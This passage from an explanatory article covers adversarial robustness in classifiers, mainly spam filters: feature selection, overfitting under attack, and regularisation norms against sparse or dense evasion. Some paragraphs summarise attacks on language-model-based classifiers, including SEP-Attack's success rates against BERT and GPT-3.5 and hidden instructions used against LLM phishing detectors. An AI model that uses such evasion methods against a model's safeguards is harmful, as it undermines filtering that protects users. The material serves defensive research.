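| Growth bound matrices | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |

Interval bound propagation calculates how far any permitted combination of swaps could move the network's output, and trains the network to give the right answer even in the worst case. Bouri and Saoud's method, growth bound matrices, penalizes how strongly the input can affect the output. Neither method merges words, so the network can still distinguish synonyms, but it learns not to react strongly to the difference.

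SEM still gave a lot of protection, but less than the other two methods and less than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Its result against PWWS was 9 points lower than in those tests. Unfamiliar synonyms can't fully explain the gap, because SEM's result was also 8 points lower against the genetic attack, which used embeddings in both papers. Differences in training or the choice of test reviews may have contributed.

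*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extended the penalty to cover how quickly the network's sensitivity changes. It reports 92.3% accuracy for the convolutional network under the PSO attack, compared with 84.3% for growth bound matrices. However, it counts only reviews that the network labelled correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 79.4%, so its accuracy under attack over all reviews was about 73%. The figures for the older defences are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which describes an ordinary random sample of reviews, so the newer method may not be an improvement in this case.

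Attacks have improved too. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planned their swaps on other networks, then tried at most ten versions of each text on the target. The attack succeeded on 99.1% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, but on only 58.8% of news articles, which are shorter. Two defended versions of BERT, neither of which used synonym encoding, still failed on 85.4% and 97.9% of the film reviews. On Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud's commercial sentiment classifier and 64.4% of the time against GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old.

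An attacker can use a language model to rephrase a whole email instead of swapping words from a list of synonyms. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a study by Afane and colleagues in which rephrasing substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint (a commercial email filter). Rephrasing can change word order and sentence structure as well as individual words, so merging synonyms accounts for only some of the changes.

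Defenders can also use language models, which may recognise a scam however the sender words it. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 and reported accuracy of up to 95% on phishing emails. Attacks on these models still succeeded 10% to 40% of the time, but they included hidden instructions and changes of language as well as rewording.

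The defender can also look for signs of the swap itself. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model originally trained to spot replaced words in a sentence. The system hides the most suspicious words from the classifier and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. A large change suggests an attack, since hiding a few words of an ordinary text usually makes little difference. The defender needs no list of synonyms and can keep "che4p" and "cheap" as separate features. But the method relies on swapped words fitting their context badly, and an email rewritten entirely by a language model may contain few words that fit badly.

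## Does overfitting still matter when there is an attacker?

Overfitting still matters, and an attacker can make it worse. More features can leave a spammer with fewer ways to evade the filter, but they also give the training algorithm more chance patterns to fit, which an attacker can exploit. The best number of features is often higher with an attacker than without one, but it is still limited.

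### Evasion as a third source of error

Bias and variance account for a classifier's avoidable errors on inputs that nobody has altered. Li and Vorobeychik argue that adversarial classification has a third source of error, which is evasion. For malicious inputs, the total is

error under attack = share missed without an attack + share caught only until the attacker changes them.

The two parts can respond differently to the number of features. In this invented example, overfitting raises the first part as the filter grows, while evasion becomes harder:

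| Features | Spam missed without an attack | Added by evasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 30% | 34% |
| 500 | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 12% | 8% | 20% |

The filter with 500 features does best under attack. A designer would choose 50 if they looked only at unmodified spam, or 5,000 if they thought only about evasion.

### Testing different numbers of features

Li and Vorobeychik looked for this pattern in three datasets. Two were the Enron and Ling-spam email collections, and the third was a set of internet advertisements from the UCI repository, a public library of datasets. They used five different splits of each one into training and test data:

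| Dataset | Training | Test | Balance | Features available | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 3,172 | 2,000 | Half spam | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 | 289 | Five legitimate emails per spam | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI | 476 | 119 | Four advertisements per other item | 200 | 5 to 200 |

They selected features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes. For each number of features, they trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, a nonlinear SVM, and a neural network. A simulated attacker then modified the malicious test inputs under either the distance-based or the equivalence-based cost function, with several cost budgets. The attacker could make unlimited queries.

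Without an attack, the error typically first reached its minimum at a certain number of features. Under attack, reaching the minimum tended to take more features, whichever cost function the attacker used. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error. Swapping words within a class could increase that error further.

One reviewer of the paper did not see the shift in most of the graphs and asked whether the third kind of error existed. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many curves have a long, nearly flat stretch. In those cases they had taken the smallest number of features that reached the minimum error, and by that rule most of the graphs showed a shift. They added that they "do not claim universality" and pointed to a case with a cost budget of 5 where evasion did not change the choice.

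The reviewer's objection weakens the evidence for the shift more than the evidence for the added error. On a flat curve, a tiny change in error can move the minimum by hundreds of features, and the UCI test sets are so small that a single mistake changes the error by 0.8 percentage points. The added error is easier to see because, according to the reply, it was in many cases several times the error from bias and variance. The experiment also provides little evidence about very large filters, because the largest Enron filter used only a third of the available words.

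Li and Vorobeychik's game-based training method, from the same paper, combines a simulated attacker with an L1 penalty, so training itself determines how many weights are zero. They report that on all three datasets, the resulting classifiers used more features as the attacker's query budget increased. This second result doesn't depend on finding the lowest point of a flat curve.

### How an attacker exploits accidental weights

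Suppose a classifier has ten useful features, each with a weight of 1, and 1,000 useless ones, to which training has accidentally given weights of 0.02 or −0.02. On ordinary inputs, the effects of the useless features mostly cancel out. If these features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.6.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can choose the direction of each shift so that the accidental weights on the useless features all push the score the same way. The useless features then move the score by 2 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1), while the ten useful ones move it by 1. Removing the useless features would cut the attacker's effect on the score by two thirds.

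A spammer who can change only a few words gains almost nothing from weights of 0.02, but can look for words that training has given large weights by chance. If "Thursday" has ended up with a weight of −1, a spammer who knows the weights can add it to every email to lower its spam score. A spammer will find many more such words in a filter that uses 20,000 words than in one that uses 500, unless the designer has enough training data to correct the weights.

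Some of the error from evasion therefore also comes from overfitting. More training data would remove the accidental weights, but an attacker could still evade a classifier whose weights were all right.

### How much data does robustness require?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much training data is needed for an artificial problem with two classes and *d* features. Each feature's average differs slightly between the two classes, but the feature is so noisy that it predicts the class poorly by itself. A classifier that adds up all the features can still do well, because much of the noise cancels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier that makes at most 1% errors, with high probability.

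Their attacker can change every feature, each by at most ε. Against this attacker, a linear classifier can reach 1% error with a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d,

provided ε is not extremely small. No training method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier will be wrong about half the time on average, which is no better than giving every input the same label. Going from 100 features to 10,000 therefore multiplies the data needed by roughly ten, although one example is still enough when there is no attack.

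The proof relies on the fact that a few noisy examples give the learner only a rough estimate of how the two classes differ, and the estimated difference is small for each feature. The attacker can cancel this difference by shifting the inputs of each class towards the other, without changing any feature by more than ε. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. This attacker uses the training data but does not need to see the classifier.

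In a second artificial problem, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need much more data under attack, but a slightly non-linear classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 does not. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is still enough. Rounding would not help a spam filter that checks which words are present, because a spammer who deletes a word changes that feature completely.

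Schmidt and colleagues found a similar need for data with real images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained to resist attacks had an accuracy of 47% on attacked test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on attacked training images. Its accuracy on clean images was about 87%. On a collection of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did as training images were added.

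### When does the number of features stop mattering?

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied an attacker who sees the trained model and can change every feature by up to ε. The best attack on a linear classifier shifts every feature by ε in the more harmful direction, which moves the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights.

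They measured the risk of overfitting by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For *n* training examples and weights whose norm is at most W, they proved that the attack adds at most

εW d^(1/q) / √n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here *p* identifies the norm that the designer limits, which is 1 for L1, 2 for L2 and infinity for L-infinity. The complexity under attack is also never less than a fixed fraction of this amount, so the dependence on *d* is real and not a result of a loose calculation. The factor d^(1/q) behaves very differently under the three norms:

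| Norm the designer limits | d^(1/q) | With 100 features | With 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | √d | 10 | 100 |
| L-infinity | d | 100 | 10,000 |

With a limit on the L1 norm, adding features does not increase the extra risk. But the table compares the norms at the same W, and a classifier may need a different W for each norm. A filter that gives 100 words a weight of 1 has an L1 norm of 100, L2 norm of 10 and L-infinity norm of 1. Multiplying each norm by its factor for 100 features gives 100 in all three cases. The L1 limit therefore helps when a classifier can use more features and do well without increasing its total weight, for example because only a few features matter. If the limit is too tight, the classifier will underfit.

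Yin and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, training each linear classifier on 1,000 images. A stronger L1 penalty narrowed the gap between training and test error under attack, both for these classifiers and for a small neural network trained on the whole collection. When they resized the images to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, the gap grew with the number of pixels.

The largest images contained no new information, since each original pixel had become four identical ones. But the attacker could change each of the four by ε, so adding pixels also gave the attacker more power. By contrast, a spammer who can change ten words gets no extra changes when the designer adds words to the filter. The theory therefore applies better to attacks that change many features slightly than to Li and Vorobeychik's spammer.

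More data helps in both cases, and much of it can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts, one for whether the classifier's predictions are correct and one for whether an attack can change them. Measuring the second part requires no correct labels, so an email provider could use its millions of unlabelled messages.

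However, training a classifier to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on clean data than ordinary training does, and Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can at first widen this gap. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), larger networks and large synthetic datasets have raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but this accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

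### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, the designer simulates attacks on the examples throughout training and trains the classifier on the modified versions. This is one of the most effective defences for neural networks, but it leads to more overfitting than ordinary training.

Neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly without getting worse on new data, so practitioners tend to train them for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this is a mistake in adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test images reached a peak and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the test error under attack rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end. Expressed as accuracy, their results for attacks that could change every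 pixel slightly were:

| Dataset | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The peak on CIFAR-10 came shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Reducing the rate more gradually smoothed the curve, but the network still overfitted and peaked lower. Larger networks were more accurate under attack but also overfitted.

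The best simple remedy was early stopping, or keeping the version of the network from before the decline. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 set-aside training images to choose when to stop, and got 53.1% accuracy under attack on the test data, compared with 53.3% for the best version they could have chosen. Without early stopping, an L1 penalty gave 47.0% and an L2 penalty 44.8%. Covering part of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

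The L1 penalty removes the dependence on dimension in Yin and colleagues' theory, but it was less useful here than early stopping. Even at its peak, the network trained with the penalty reached only 51.4%. Early stopping also allowed standard adversarial training to match TRADES, a newer method that had appeared to be a substantial improvement.

### Recent explanations and remedies

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be right.

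One is that the network memorises unusual examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. The network could reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the 5,000 hardest images when adversarial training included those images, but its accuracy on them was 0% when they were left out. Apparently, nothing the network learned from the other images helped with the hardest ones.

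Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised test accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 53.4%, whereas removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. But removing the hard images also lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. The loss could be more serious for a spam filter, because the hardest training emails may include the ones that spammers have already disguised.

Lee and colleagues' remedy keeps the hard examples but trains the network to make less confident predictions on them. Ordinary training pushes the network towards giving the correct label a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target, to 90% for example, and divides the rest among the other labels. Smoothing each label in proportion to the example's difficulty gave 54.0% accuracy under attack and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.1%. Applying the same average amount of smoothing equally to every example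 gave 52.0% accuracy under attack.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the network discards useful features late in training. Wheels, for instance, help separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Once the training error is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5%, while their measure of features shared between classes fell from 25.6 to 9.0.

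This resembles harmful feature selection, except that the network does it through its weights, without a designer choosing to drop any features. The evidence is mainly that the two declines happen together, supported by proofs for a simple linear model with three classes. The explanation also requires at least three classes, because a feature that is equally common in spam and legitimate email can't help to separate them. It may therefore have little relevance to spam filters.

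Wei and colleagues found that softer labels, taken from another trained network, preserved the shared features and largely prevented the decline. Lee and colleagues' smoothing has a similar effect on training, so we can't tell from the success of soft labels which explanation is correct.

Other researchers look for the cause in the training objective. Standard adversarial training uses a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because error counts are hard to optimise directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the simulated attacker's objective with one tied more closely to misclassification, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a related training method and attributes the overfitting to that method's failure to account for the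 difference between the training sample and the population it comes from.

Preventing the decline doesn't necessarily raise peak accuracy by much. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) combines the network's weights from different stages of training and reports a minimal gap between the best and final versions. The method's accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the best of four older methods on three datasets. A defender who already uses early stopping would probably gain little more than that.

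### Overfitting to the assumed attack

A classifier can also learn to resist the attack simulated in training without becoming much harder to evade in other ways. A clear example is fast adversarial training, which saves computation by building each simulated attack in one step instead of several. Wei and colleagues describe how accuracy under attack can suddenly fall to almost zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the limited directions that a one-step attack explores.

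Remedies for ordinary overfitting do not reliably prevent this collapse. In the same paper, an L2 penalty failed to keep training stable, and limiting the size of the weights helped only partly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one strong fast method avoided the collapse in only half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. As the title indicates, a designer could not have foreseen the collapse from the training loss alone.

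The two kinds of overfitting require different tests. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the training spam after the simulated attack, 75% of new spam after the same attack, and 40% of that new spam after a different attack. Only the emails changed between the first two measurements, so the 20-point drop shows overfitting to the training sample. The further 35-point drop suggests overfitting to the assumed attack, provided both attackers had the same attack budget, because the filter was tested on the same emails under a different attack.

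To detect overfitting to the sample, a defender can set aside some emails, run the usual simulated attack on them at intervals during training, and stop when the results get worse. The defender needs a separate set of emails for the final test, since the first set has already influenced when to stop.

To detect overfitting to the attack, the defender has to vary the attack rather than add more emails to that test. The variations could allow more steps, start from different emails, or use a method that does not rely on the classifier's weights. They should include strong attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that common attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Even a varied set of attacks can miss what real spammers do, so spam that users report after it passes the filter is useful additional evidence.

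The same mistake can affect the choice of features. If the simulated spammer only deletes words, the designer may choose a set of features that resists deletion but is easy to evade with synonyms. The designer can check for this by testing the same feature sets under both the distance-based and equivalence-based cost functions and seeing whether the best number of features changes.

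## Which regularisation protects against which attacker?

The best choice of regularisation depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. A sparse attack changes few features, possibly by a lot, as when a spammer rewrites the three most suspicious words in an email. A dense attack changes many features by a little, as when someone slightly alters every pixel of an image. For linear classifiers, an L-infinity penalty, which evens out the weights, protects against sparse attacks, and an L1 penalty, which discards features, protects against dense ones. Using an L1 penalty to save computation may therefore make a spam filter easier to evade by changing a few words.

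### The smallest change that evades a linear classifier

Suppose the score of a malicious input x exceeds the threshold T by a gap g = w·x − T. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs a δ that lowers the score by g. How large δ has to be depends on the weights w and on how we measure its size.

For any norm, the dual norm of the weights is the furthest that a change of size 1 can move the score:

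‖w‖\* = max w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Doubling a change doubles its effect on the score, so a change of size r can lower the score by at most r‖w‖\*. The smallest change that gets the input through therefore has size

g / ‖w‖\*.

We can find the dual norm by working out the attacker's best move. If the size of a change is measured by its total across all features (the L1 norm), the attacker does best to put all of it on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is L-infinity. If size is measured by the largest change to any one feature (the L-infinity norm), the best attack is the dense one that Yin and colleagues analysed, which shifts every feature by the same amount, and the dual norm is L1. If size is measured by straight-line distance (the L2 norm), the attacker does best to change each feature in proportion to its weight, and the dual norm is also L2.

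Compare a concentrated classifier, with weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and an even one, with four weights of 2. If an input has a gap of 4 under both, the smallest evading changes are:

| Size of a change | Dual norm | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | L-infinity | 4/4 = 1 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | L2 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | L1 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

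A sparse attacker has to make twice as much change to evade the even classifier as to evade the concentrated one. A dense attacker has to change each feature only half as much to evade the even classifier, because shifting all four features by 0.5 lowers its score by 4. Three of those four shifts have no effect on the concentrated classifier's score.

A penalty that shrinks the weights helps only if training also keeps the gaps wide. If a designer simply halves every weight and the threshold, the gap and the dual norm both halve, so the attacker needs the same change as before.

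The formula also works when some features cost more to change than others. Under Lowd and Meek's cost function, the dual norm is the largest value of |wᵢ|/aᵢ, so a feature that costs the attacker five times as much to change can safely have five times the weight. In the five-word filter from the first section, where adding a harmless word cost 1 and misspelling "pills" cost 5, the largest ratio is 3/1, for "meeting". The email's gap was 3.5, so the formula gives a minimum cost of about 1.17. The true minimum was 2, because the spammer can add "meeting" only once and then needs another word. For word-presence filters, the formula gives a lower limit on the attack cost.

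### Training against worst-case changes

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) proves that, for the hinge loss, adding a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker. The hinge loss is the measure of training error that SVMs use. An example adds nothing to the loss if its score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. Otherwise it adds the amount by which its score falls short of that margin.

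Let yᵢ be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, and let b stand for −T. Suppose an attacker can disturb the *m* training examples by δ₁, …, δₘ, with a total budget of c:

‖δ₁‖\* + … + ‖δₘ‖\* ≤ c

The highest loss the attacker can cause,

max Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)),

is then exactly equal to the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖.

The same weights therefore minimise both expressions. The theorem's only condition on the data is that no linear classifier can label every training example correctly.

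The proof shows why this condition matters. Disturbing an example by r raises its loss by at most r‖w‖, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖ however the attacker divides the budget. Under the condition, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example already adds to the loss, so the attacker can reach the maximum by using the whole budget on it. If every example were correct by a wide margin, a small disturbance might not raise the loss at all, and the penalty would be larger than the harm the attacker could do.

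The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. An L-infinity penalty is therefore the right choice against sparse attacks, which the L1 norm measures, and an L1 penalty is right against dense attacks, which the L-infinity norm measures. This agrees with the table above.

The theorem is more useful for choosing the norm than for choosing the size of the penalty. It assumes that the attacker has one budget to split across all the training examples, but a real spammer can rewrite every spam email. If each of 1,000 spam emails changed by the full budget, the total change would be 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues consider it too conservative to protect against the worst change to every example at once, which is reasonable for noise but less so for spam. The theorem also allows the attacker to alter legitimate emails, which spammers do not control.

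The equivalence also gives another reason why regularisation limits overfitting. Xu and colleagues treat new emails as disturbed copies of the training emails, since the two differ only a little. A classifier whose loss stays low under small disturbances should do about as well on the new emails as on the training emails. They use this idea to prove that an SVM's error approaches the best achievable as the training data grow.

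Designers who know more about the likely changes can build a more specific penalty. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken in varying light, where every pixel may change a lot but all change by nearly the same amount. They derive a penalty for exactly this set of changes, and the resulting training problem can still be solved efficiently.

They also extended their analysis to non-linear SVMs, which apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, with a theorem relating robustness to changes in the transformed input to robustness to changes in the original one. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to that theorem. The equivalence for linear classifiers does not rely on the theorem.

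### The octagonal penalty

An L-infinity penalty saves little computation, because it sets few weights to zero, while an L1 penalty tends to leave the remaining weights uneven. Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty, which is a weighted average of the two:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The designer chooses ρ between 0 and 1. The name comes from the shape of the permitted weights. With two weights, the diamond of the L1 penalty and the square of the L-infinity penalty combine into an octagon. Its corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero, and on the diagonals, where both weights have the same absolute value. The penalty therefore encourages both zero weights and weights of equal absolute value.

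Suppose that training without a penalty would give three words weights of 4, 3 and 0.3, and that moving a weight away from its value adds the square of the distance to the training error. With λ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the best weights are:

| Penalty | Strong word | Medium word | Weak word | Evenness (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| L1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| L-infinity | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
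| Octagonal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The L1 penalty removes the weak word but gives the strong word twice the weight of the medium one. The octagonal penalty also removes the weak word, and it gives the other two equal weights. It could also reduce overfitting compared with the L-infinity penalty, which leaves the weak word's weight at 0.3 even if that weight is an accident of the training data.

The octagonal penalty also corresponds to a particular attacker, one who can shift every feature slightly and make further changes to a few of them, under a separate limit. This follows from the proof by Xu and colleagues, which works for any bounded, symmetric set of changes. Raising ρ shifts the protection towards the changes to a few features.

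Demontis and colleagues tested the penalty on tasks including spam and malware detection, and reported that it can improve security and sparsity. A designer who has plenty of computing power and expects only sparse attacks has less reason to use it, because a plain L-infinity penalty matches that attacker more closely.

In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), from the same group, found that a linear classifier could become much more secure if the designer matched the regularisation penalty to the attack and weighted mistakes on the two classes differently during training. Their experiments covered spam and malicious PDF files. If missing a malicious file counts more than blocking a legitimate one, for example, the trained classifier will tend to give malicious files higher scores. The attacker then has to lower a file's score further to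 evade detection, but the classifier probably also blocks more legitimate files.

### Training against the worst deletions

Instead of choosing a penalty that corresponds to an attack, a designer can put the attack directly into the training error. Globerson and Roweis did this for an attacker who can delete any *K* features from each input, where deleting a feature means setting it to zero. The attacker does the most damage by deleting the features that contribute most to the correct label. The worst-case hinge loss for one example is therefore

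max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + s),

where s is the sum of the *K* largest values of y wⱼxⱼ. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of these losses over all examples),

where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm and C sets the balance between the two terms.

In the five-word filter, the email with "cheap", "pills" and "offer" scores 3.5 above the threshold, so its ordinary hinge loss is 0. With *K* = 1, the attacker deletes "pills", which has a weight of 4, and the loss becomes 1 − 3.5 + 4 = 1.5. If the three words had weights of 2.5, 2.5 and 2 instead, the email would have the same score, but the worst deletion would leave it 1 above the threshold and the loss would still be 0. Training to minimise the loss after the worst deletion therefore favours more even weights without an explicit penalty on uneven ones.

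Globerson and Roweis first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features. The labelling rule gave the first feature a weight of 5 and the others −2 each, so any sensible training method would rely heavily on the first. They then deleted that feature from the test examples with varying probability. An ordinary SVM's error rose as deletion became more likely, while their method's error, with *K* = 1, stayed roughly constant.

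They also trained both methods on only 50 emails from a public collection that records 57 features per email. Their method made fewer errors than the SVM after random deletions, and even when nothing was missing. They suggest either the email changed over time or the SVM had overfitted. On a second collection, from one author's mailbox, their method was better until about 20 of the 185 words were missing. Beyond that, both methods did no better than giving every email the more common label.

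The best *K* was usually much smaller than the number of deleted features. In one test with handwritten digits, *K* = 25 worked best when 50 pixels were deleted. The experiment deleted pixels at random, which does less damage than the worst-case deletions the method prepares for. The researchers also chose *K* using separate examples with the same number of deletions as the test set. A defender can't do that without knowing how many words spammers will change.

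In spam filtering, the method accounts for misspelt and missing words but not added ones, so a spammer could still insert words with large negative weights. Training also takes a lot of computation, because the number of variables grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of features. With 1,000 of each, there are about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

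### Limiting the largest weight

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, kept the idea of worst-case deletion but replaced the L2 penalty with a limit on the L-infinity norm. They argue that an L2 penalty still lets training put a large weight on one very informative feature and small weights on the rest. An L1 penalty concentrates the weight even more. They conclude that sparsity makes a classifier more vulnerable to an attacker who corrupts features. Limiting the largest weight means the classifier has to use many features to reach a high score.

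Their method also lets the designer give each feature a value, and the attacker can delete any set of features whose total value stays within a budget. The values could reflect how informative the features are, so that deleting an important feature uses more of the budget.

To illustrate the problem, Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features and reversed each label with a probability of 20%. They then added two more features, each an exact copy of the resulting label. Both their method and an SVM made no errors when one copy was missing from the test data. When both were missing, the results were:

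| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| SVM | 47.7% |
| Limit on the largest weight | 22% |

The SVM did little better than guessing because it had put nearly all its weight on the two copies. The other method came close to the best possible error, about 20%. But the designers had given it useful information by setting the value of each copy to 10, the value of each ordinary feature to 1, and the attack budget to 20, exactly enough to delete both copies.

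Dekel and Shamir also tested their method on real data, using spam and handwritten digits, with a simulated attacker who deleted the most valuable features from each test example. An ordinary SVM lost accuracy much faster than their classifiers. Their method also clearly beat Globerson and Roweis's in the earlier test with 50 training examples and random deletions.

Having many features helps for another reason if the attacker can choose which features to corrupt but not their new values. Suppose a classifier has 400 features with equal weights of 1, and each adds 0.1 to the correct side on average. The attacker corrupts 100 of them, which are replaced with random values of +1 or −1. The other 300 add about 30, while the random values mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of 10. With 1,600 features and 400 corrupted, the uncorrupted features add about 120 and the standard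 deviation is 20. Dekel and Shamir show in general that the useful part grows in proportion to the number of features, but the noise grows only with the square root of the number corrupted. This requires the features to carry a lot of overlapping information. The protection also fails if the attacker chooses the new values, since the corrupted features can then all push the score in the same direction.

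Computation also limits this approach. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) developed a faster way to train the classifier in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, an extended version of the paper, but training time still grows with the square of the number of features. They also proposed an alternative that needs less computation. It processes one example at a time and keeps every weight within the limit, but seems to be slightly less accurate.

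### Training on random deletions

A designer can also train on inputs with randomly deleted features. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) did this mainly to reduce overfitting. They reasoned that deleting a few words from a document rarely changes its topic, so a training email with some words missing is a plausible new email with the same label.

Making many altered copies of every email would take a lot of computation. van der Maaten and colleagues instead calculate the average loss over all possible deletions, which has the same effect as training on infinitely many copies. Suppose each feature is deleted with probability *q*, and the surviving values are divided by 1 − *q* to keep their average the same. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, the average loss is the ordinary loss plus

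q/(1 − q) × Σ wⱼ² × (the average of xⱼ² over the training data).

Randomly deleting features during training produces a squared L2 penalty with a different strength for each feature. In a word-presence filter, the average of xⱼ² is the fraction of emails that contain the word, so a weight on a common word adds more to the penalty than the same weight on a rare one. Adding random noise of equal variance to every feature instead produces the ordinary squared L2 penalty.

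Random deletion reduced overfitting. It lowered the test error by up to 22% on Amazon product reviews, where each type of product had about 2,000 training reviews and 20,000 words. Deleting 80% to 90% of the words worked best, and the error rose sharply above 90%. In many of the experiments, adding an ordinary L2 penalty brought no further benefit.

Random deletion also made classifiers more robust to missing features. When half the pixels were missing from images of handwritten digits, classifiers trained with random deletion performed 40% to 60% better, depending on the loss function. A classifier can't rely on one feature that is absent from many of the training copies, so it learns to give weight to other features that carry the same information.

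With one common loss function, this method did better than Globerson and Roweis's at every level of deletion. Van der Maaten and colleagues take this as evidence that preparing for average deletions is better than preparing for the worst ones, which they consider much rarer in practice. But they tested only random deletions, which their method prepares for. A spammer who knows the weights would delete the words that matter most to the classifier, and Globerson and Roweis's method could easily do better in that case.

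## How can features be selected with the attacker in mind?

A defender can simulate evasion attacks while selecting features, and prefer sets that are both accurate and hard to evade. Methods that select only for accuracy may discard a word that adds little accuracy on ordinary email but would force a spammer to make one more change. Zhang and colleagues added simulated attacks to a wrapper method. Li and Vorobeychik added them to training, so that it sets the weights and selects the features at the same time.

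### Adding a security score to a wrapper method

Zhang and colleagues look for the set of *m* features, θ, that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ).

G is the classifier's estimated clean accuracy with those features, S is its hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much security counts. They build the set by forward selection, with a simulated attack in each round:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each remaining feature in turn to the current set, train a classifier on the result, and estimate its accuracy on examples held out from training.
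3. Attack each of these classifiers and record the average number of changes needed to evade it.
4. Keep the feature with the highest combined score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set has *m* features.

A second version applies the same combined score to backward elimination. Both versions differ from an ordinary wrapper only in the security term.

Hardness of evasion can depend on the size of the set, so a fixed λ could give security more weight in some rounds than in others. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues divide each candidate's hardness by the highest value in that round. In this invented example, the filter already has some words and the designer is choosing the next one:

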